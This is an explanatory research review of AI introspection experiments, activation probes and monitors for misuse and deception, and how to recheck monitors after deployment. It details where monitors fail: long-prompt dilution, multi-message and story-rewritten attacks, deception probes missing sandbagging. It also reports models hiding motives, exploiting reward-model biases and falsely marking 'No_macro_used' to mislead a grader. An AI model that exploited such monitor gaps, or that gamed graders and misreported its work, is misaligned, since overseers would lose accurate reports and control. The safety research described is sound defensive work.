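Lindsey computed a pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording Claude's activation just before its reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activation for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the "dust" pattern to Claude's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

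A report counted as correct only if the model said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, announced the detection before mentioning the concept, and wrote coherently. The order matters because a planted pattern can make a model talk about the concept, and a model that had already started writing about dust could infer the planted thought from its own words.

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 met all four requirements on about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted pattern, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A positive report is therefore good evidence of a planted pattern in this setting. A denial is weak evidence against one, because if half of the trials contain a planted pattern, a denial lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. In one trial where Lindsey had planted "ocean",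 Opus said "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" just after denying that it had detected anything.

Two controls make simple explanations less likely. Planting a pattern did not make Opus answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Opus also did about as well (18%) when the prompt let it discuss any concept after a denial, so it was not claiming detections just to be able to mention the planted concept. But when Lindsey did not tell Opus what to look for and just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it recognised the planted concept.

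Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as though Opus had written it, then asked whether Opus had meant to say it. Opus normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the "bread" pattern in the activations before that word, Opus tended to say it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text. In the photograph experiment, people accepted the wrong face even though nobody had altered their earlier state.

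### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected a planted thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ranges were 4% to 32% for detection and 1% to 13% for naming the right concept.

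The wrong guesses had little to do with the planted concept. Qwen guessed "apple" in 75% of its 4,733 wrong answers, and Llama did so in 21% of its own. Their other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's account invent reasons.

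A visible clue helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect it. When the researchers inserted the planted word earlier in the conversation as the model's own reply, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6% to 24% at one layer. The largest gain in detection at any layer was from 23% to 34%. Neither model reported detecting a planted pattern when the word appeared without one.

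Planted patterns also made Qwen more likely to answer yes to strange questions. At one of the settings where it detected planted thoughts well, it reported them more often than it claimed to feel that it had hands (29% of cases) or agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received the thought as to say that it had received one itself, so detections at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

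*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the best evidence that detection involves more than a tendency to say "yes". The researchers subtracted one easily detected concept's activation pattern from another's in Gemma 3 27B, and in 23% of pairs, both the difference and its opposite triggered a detection. If detection came only from a single direction that made the model agree, at most one of the two could have triggered it. They traced detection to features that respond to a disturbance and suppress later features, which otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

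Training strongly affects these self-reports. Before chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a planted pattern about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Among the released training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to detect planted patterns first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training can also hide this ability. In the chat version of Gemma, deleting the direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 11% to 64% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7%. A model may therefore deny an internal state because it learned in training to deny having any.

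### Whether detection is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. Second, the model must represent its own state as a state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually large could detect interventions reliably but would fail the second condition.

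They accept that Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, but argue that the model may only detect that something is odd. To test this, they added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When a separate answer for tampering with the prompt was added, Llama was near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

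One reply is that a system could monitor its own state without knowing what had disturbed it. Singh and colleagues accept this, and do not claim that the models lack introspection. The strongest reply is the circuit in Gemma, because it shows a specific process behind the reports. They call that work a first step towards the kind of evidence they want. But a circuit that responds to disturbances could also be a more elaborate version of the program that checks for large activations, so the second condition remains unproven. Even a report that something has disturbed the model could be useful to an auditor, provided that the auditor does not trust the model's account of the cause.

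Other apparent successes fail the first condition. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked them to predict whether their activations' preference for the true answer was low, medium or high. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and were right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively. The models could therefore have succeeded without examining their internal states.

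The best-controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues discuss comes from Plunkett and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes of, say, a flat or a holiday. The weights never appeared in the training data. When asked in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered, GPT-4o gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. The original model's answers correlated at only 0.10, which shows that common sense was not enough to guess the weights. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to 0.74 on new kinds of choice. GPT-4o might still have been recalling stored facts about its preferences rather than observing its decisions as it made them.

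### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) claim in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that models can learn to explain themselves better than other models can explain them. However, they trained a copy of the monitored model to explain the original, which they left unchanged, so in practice these explainers are also separate monitors.

One task was to describe the kind of text that activates a given internal pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with existing automatic descriptions used as the right answers. The table gives two scores out of 100 for each explainer. The first measures agreement with those descriptions, and the second measures how well the explainer's descriptions of whole activations predict where similar activations occur in new text.

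| Explainer | Agreement with existing descriptions | Score on whole activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained converter | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained converter | 74 | 34 |

The converter translates the monitored model's activations into a form that the larger Llama can use. Singh and colleagues object that a model's advantage in explaining itself comes from this kind of compatibility, since a copy already works with the same internal patterns and an unrelated model has to learn to translate them. The table supports this objection, because Llama 3 8B, a closely related but separate model, did as well as the copy, and a better converter greatly improved the larger Llama's scores.

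The best evidence that a copy's advantage extends beyond reading compatible activations comes from a task in which the explainers received only text. Qwen3 8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainers had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a trained Llama and 9% for an untrained Qwen. However, a copy may predict Qwen's answer by carrying out much the same calculation, which does not require it to observe its own states.

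Whatever the cause, a copy of the monitored model is a sensible starting point for a monitor. With under 1% of the training patterns, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on descriptions. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than the Llama copy's.

### Written confidence and internal signals

The most direct comparison between a self-report and a separate monitor tests how well each distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations at the end of its solutions to 100 maths problems. On 200 new problems, the probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On average, the model rated its right solutions 4.87 out of 5 and its wrong ones 4.55.

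The result was weaker for four other models, whose probes had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85 on new problems. Part of the signal may also come from the difficulty of the problem. When Yuan and colleagues sampled twelve solutions to each problem and used the probe to pick one, 62% of the picks were right, compared with 56% for picking at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. The probe did give wrong solutions higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, but only 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

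Yuan and colleagues describe the models as aware of errors they conceal. Their evidence does not establish this, because a probe can find a pattern that the model does not use. Steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation for the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In three model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters, they fitted one probe for how often a model answers a question correctly and another for the confidence it writes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Different weights can fit the same data almost equally well, so they also compared sets of ten directions for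 each property, and found them about as unrelated as random sets.

They then used the accuracy probe to correct the written confidence, steering the model on each question towards the confidence implied by the probe's estimate. On maths problems, this lowered the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more permanent version, in which researchers replace the confidence stated in a model's own solutions with a probe's score and train the model on the result. Both methods make the self-report depend on a separate monitor, so the monitor's mistakes can carry over into the report.

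The gap is smaller in some other tests. For news forecasts, Sarfati and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for written confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes improved the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on recall and logical reasoning. At the other extreme, Torrielli and colleagues found that the numbers activation oracles write are useless.

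A model's written confidence can also reflect a real internal state that differs from the one the user asked about. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), written confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Steering along a direction specific to written confidence also changed how often Gemma abstained. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces written confidence to a state that forms near the answer and is retrieved later. A probe trained on right and wrong answers is usually a better guide to whether to trust an answer, but it requires labelled examples and access to activations.

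### What the human evidence can contribute

Tests from research on people's self-reports can also be used on models. A tester can compare the model's reports with those of an outsider who sees only the text, change the outcome of a choice and ask the model to explain it, or check whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The research also suggests which failures to look for, especially plausible explanations that miss the real cause of a choice.

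Studies of human self-report do not provide an estimate of how reliable any model is. People noticed 13% of swapped photographs and Opus correctly reported 20% of planted thoughts, but these rates come from different tasks with different criteria, so neither helps predict the other. Models also learn from human text, so they could imitate human mistakes without sharing the process behind them.

Advice on how to ask people for self-reports may not carry over to models. Ericsson and Simon recommended asking questions during a task, but in Miao and Ungar's experiments, asking for an answer and a confidence rating together made the written confidence worse. When the prompt asked only for the rating, the internal directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. A test of a model's self-reports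 should therefore use the same wording as the questions the model will face in use.

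## Keeping a monitor accurate in use

Engineers usually fix a monitor's weights and threshold before they deploy it, but the inputs keep changing afterwards. Users may paste in longer documents or spread one request over several messages. Further training of the monitored model can also make the monitor less accurate. A monitor can therefore pass every test before release and fail months later.

### From short prompts to very long ones

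Google DeepMind's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that a change in prompt length alone can make a probe fail. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short single messages. They then tested the probes on harmful requests surrounded by so much code that the prompts came close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

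A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the average is 2 in a 200-token prompt, well above a threshold of zero, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones.

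The researchers therefore changed how the probe combines tokens. One new design, MultiMax, has several sets of weights, takes the highest-scoring token for each set and adds up these maximum scores. Another finds the highest-scoring run of ten consecutive tokens:

score = max over t of (Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the score of token j, aⱼ is its attention weight, and the sums run from token t − 9 to token t. In the example, the highest-scoring run lies inside the harmful request, and its score is 5 however long the prompt is.

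| Way of combining tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest run of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

MultiMax caught almost every long attack but raised many more false alarms, the usual drawback of taking a maximum. A version with more sets of weights flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens makes the score less sensitive to a single odd token.

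Training on long prompts worked about as well as the ten-token design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the probe's code, producing about 2,500 designs. The two they selected also relied on maximum scores, and the later one missed 4.8% of long attacks.

### What the new probes still missed

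The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages. Only 41 of the training prompts were attacks of this kind. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, and flagged 11% of harmless multi-message conversations about security.

A prompted classifier, which is a language model instructed to judge the text, handled some of these cases better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used this way, missed 14% of the attacks spread over several messages and 21% of the rewritten ones, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless conversations. No method did best on every kind of input.

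The probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the prompted classifiers use, so the researchers combined the two in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt first. Prompts that score below a low threshold go through, those above a high threshold trigger an alarm, and the rest go to the classifier.

The researchers compared the options using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Alone, the ten-token probe had an error of 2.6% and Flash had 2.0%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either achieved alone. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals for most options overlap.

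A cascade cannot correct mistakes that the probe makes confidently. In the example with 900,000 tokens, the averaging probe would give the attack almost the same score as harmless code, so the prompt would never reach the classifier. A developer who adds a classifier still has to test the probe on new kinds of input.

### A probe trained on another model's labels

More training data can also make a probe more robust, but someone has to label the data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token and uses a small recurrent network to keep a running summary of the conversation so far. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of AI agents' conversations. Each chunk contains one request, action or explanation and has its own label,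 so the probe learns to flag a harmful request but not the refusal that follows it.

The researchers set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in their validation data. On the test data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks. With 64 simultaneous users, monitoring slowed Beam's output by 0.6% when the probe had its own extra GPU and by 4.8% when it shared one with Beam.

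A language model produced all the training and test labels. For each chunk, this judge answered a fixed set of questions about the company's policy. If different plausible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabelled and did not count in the test. The 93.1% therefore measures agreement with the judge on chunks where it reached a clear verdict. If the judge mislabels a routine administrative command as an attack, the probe can learn the same mistake, and the test will count it as correct.

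This also complicates the comparison with Kimi K3. Both monitors used the same policy, but only the probe had trained on the judge's labels, so part of its lead may come from learning the judge's labelling patterns. Security experts could estimate how much by relabelling a random sample of chunks, including some that the judge left out.

The probe's lead was much smaller on a public test with its own labels, which contained 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity. At the same thresholds, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. When the researchers considered only false positive rates below 10%, all three text-reading models they tested did better than the probe. The labels may not be the only reason for the smaller lead, since the probe had trained on long conversations and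 these were isolated requests.

The false alarm rate also depended heavily on the type of traffic. The same thresholds flagged 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an outside firm's automated attacker had carried out on Beam. With monitoring, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so the result does not show how well the probe would withstand someone who could learn from its alarms. Both the probe and the text-reading models also became less accurate as conversations grew longer, though few of the conversations were very long. It is not yet known whether the probe works on other deployed systems.

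### Why misuse is an easier case than hidden beliefs

Someone who asks for help with a cyberattack usually has to describe what they want, so an expert can label many requests by reading them. A language model can also check the text when a probe's score is inconclusive. Neither is possible when a model holds a belief that it never expresses.

Monitors can detect much misuse from text alone, without using activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after it replies. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates again depend on another model's judgement, but the method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

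The misuse probes show that activation monitoring can run fast enough, and on little enough compute, for everyday use. They are weak evidence about monitors for deception, because the hardest part of building those is finding reliable labels.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception

Even with good labels, a probe trained on one kind of deception may not detect another. Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on honest and deceptive replies by Llama 3.1 8B in roleplaying scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one where the model deliberately performed badly.

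Yoo and Skapars tested whether the activations lacked the necessary information or the probe failed to use it. They reduced the activations to their first 100 principal components, the directions at right angles to one another along which the training activations vary most. New probes that used only these components, trained on labelled examples from each of the three datasets, scored 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869 on examples left out of training. The information was therefore present, but the original probe relied on directions that did not carry over.

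Probes that used only a small set of components performed almost as well as probes trained on the new datasets. A search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, while the probe's weights still came from the roleplaying data. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. But the search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer usually doesn't have. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe did not help, because most of them failed to carry over.

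The researchers then tried to choose components without any data from the new datasets. For each component, they took the eight roleplaying examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest. A language model described the difference between the two groups and rated how well that difference would apply elsewhere. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in each of two runs.

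| Probe | Insider trading (the harder set) | Deliberately poor performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on roleplaying, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplaying, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplaying, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components from their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for deliberately poor performance. On the easier insider trading set, there was too little room for improvement to compare the methods.

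According to the descriptions, the original probe relied on surface features of the roleplaying scenarios, while the components that carried over captured the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. The researchers did not test this by changing the activations, and they studied only one model and one training dataset. The method is worth trying when labels are scarce, but an AUROC of 0.662 is still too low to rely on.

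### What NLA descriptions added to an audit

Written descriptions can be useful even when many of their claims are false, if someone investigates them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide its motive. The model acted on 47 of the 52 biases in the invented study.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the research that introduced this model organism. In different runs, they gave the agent different combinations of tools, including conversations with the model, NLA descriptions, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. The agent had to form and test its own hypotheses, then submit a report on the root cause of the model's behaviour and as many odd behaviours, or quirks, as it could find.

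Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and a report won if it established that the model knew its behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Opus's instructions until its grades matched theirs.

The effect on the win rate depended on what else the agent could use:

- Without access to training data, agents with an NLA could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible.
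- With access to all of the training data, an NLA also raised the win rate.
- With access to only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, an NLA brought no benefit. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately.

Agents that could search all of the data did worse than those that could search only the pretraining data, apparently because they expected to find the cause in the later training data and searched mainly there. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It revealed individual biases, such as the preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

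The NLA did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply and then read descriptions of the activations behind it. Some of these labelled the behaviour as one of the "known reward model biases". The descriptions helped explain a quirk that the agent had already seen by ordinary questioning, so an auditor still needs a good way to find quirks.

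It is less clear whether the descriptions reported what the activations encoded at that moment. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the invented study before NLA training. When it detected a recipe with chocolate, the information about the study may have come from its own weights. This hardly matters for finding the root cause, because the audited model learned the same information, but it would matter if an auditor used the description to argue that the model was thinking about reward models as it wrote the recipe. Running the same verbaliser on activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the study, would help distinguish these explanations.

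The researchers also knew which layer to read because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has no earlier work to show which layer to read.

### Generating hypotheses and giving verdicts

A false description can do serious harm if a company relies on it to decide whether to release a model or ban a user, but it does little harm if people only use it to choose what to check next.

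During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, researchers examined a task that the model had to complete without macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable in its script, "No_macro_used", to true. NLA descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it. Anyone who reads the script can see that the value is wrong, but the descriptions also suggest a motive. An investigator could test for that motive by repeating the task with and without signs that a grader will read the script. If the variable appears equally often in both cases, the motive becomes less likely.

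In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave 48 as the answer to a problem although its working led to 24. The descriptions helped the researchers trace this behaviour to the model's training data. Like the examples of unexpected Russian replies, the training data was evidence independent of the verbaliser. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, in its paper highlights of May and June, similarly concludes that NLAs are already worth using in pre-release audits if investigators use them to generate hypotheses and check those independently.

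A probe score can also serve as a reason to investigate further rather than as a final verdict. When the monitored state is rare, most alarms may be false even if the probe is accurate, so a second check is often essential. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal agents. Its first layer consists of activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The system also includes a human response.

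Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text as the basis of monitors it runs in production, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of harmful incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is the concern that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve.

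### A schedule of rechecks

*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. When developers deploy a monitor, they should therefore plan further tests and decide which results would make them stop relying on it.

| When | What to test | What it can reveal |
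| --- | --- | --- |
| At regular intervals, such as every month | A fresh, labelled sample of current traffic and newly built positive cases | Whether changes in the inputs have affected false alarms or misses |
| Before a change to the product, such as a higher length limit | Positive and negative cases of the new kind | Whether the monitor works under conditions absent from earlier tests |
| After every update to the monitored model | The unchanged monitor on an established test set, with activations from the updated model | Whether the update has affected the monitor |

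The regular tests need fresh examples. If neither the monitor nor the monitored model changes, an old test set will produce the same scores even when users' requests have changed completely.

A moderate sample is enough to notice a large rise in false alarms. Suppose a monitor is meant to flag 1% of harmless responses, and people label 1,000 recent responses as harmless. The monitor should flag about ten of them. If its false alarm rate were still 1%, it would flag twenty or more only about 0.3% of the time, so a count that high would be a good reason to review the threshold.

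Missed cases are harder to measure. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about one. Labelling only the flagged responses doesn't help, because it leaves out the ones the monitor missed. Testers therefore have to add cases they know are positive. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks in addition to audits of current traffic. If a language model labels the samples, people should check some of its labels, including some that agree with the monitor.

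After a model update, comparing the frozen probe with one refitted to the updated model shows whether the monitor needs retraining. Not every update requires a new monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that NLAs seemed to work well on differently trained versions of the same Claude model, although they did not study this carefully.

Old labels may no longer be correct after the monitored model is updated. Labels for users' requests carry over, because a request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whichever model receives it. But an updated model may have different beliefs, so a statement that was a lie for the old version may be an honest mistake for the new one. Before retesting a deception monitor, the tester has to establish what the updated model believes. Model organisms built from the old version are also poor substitutes for the updated model, so the tester may have to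 build new ones.
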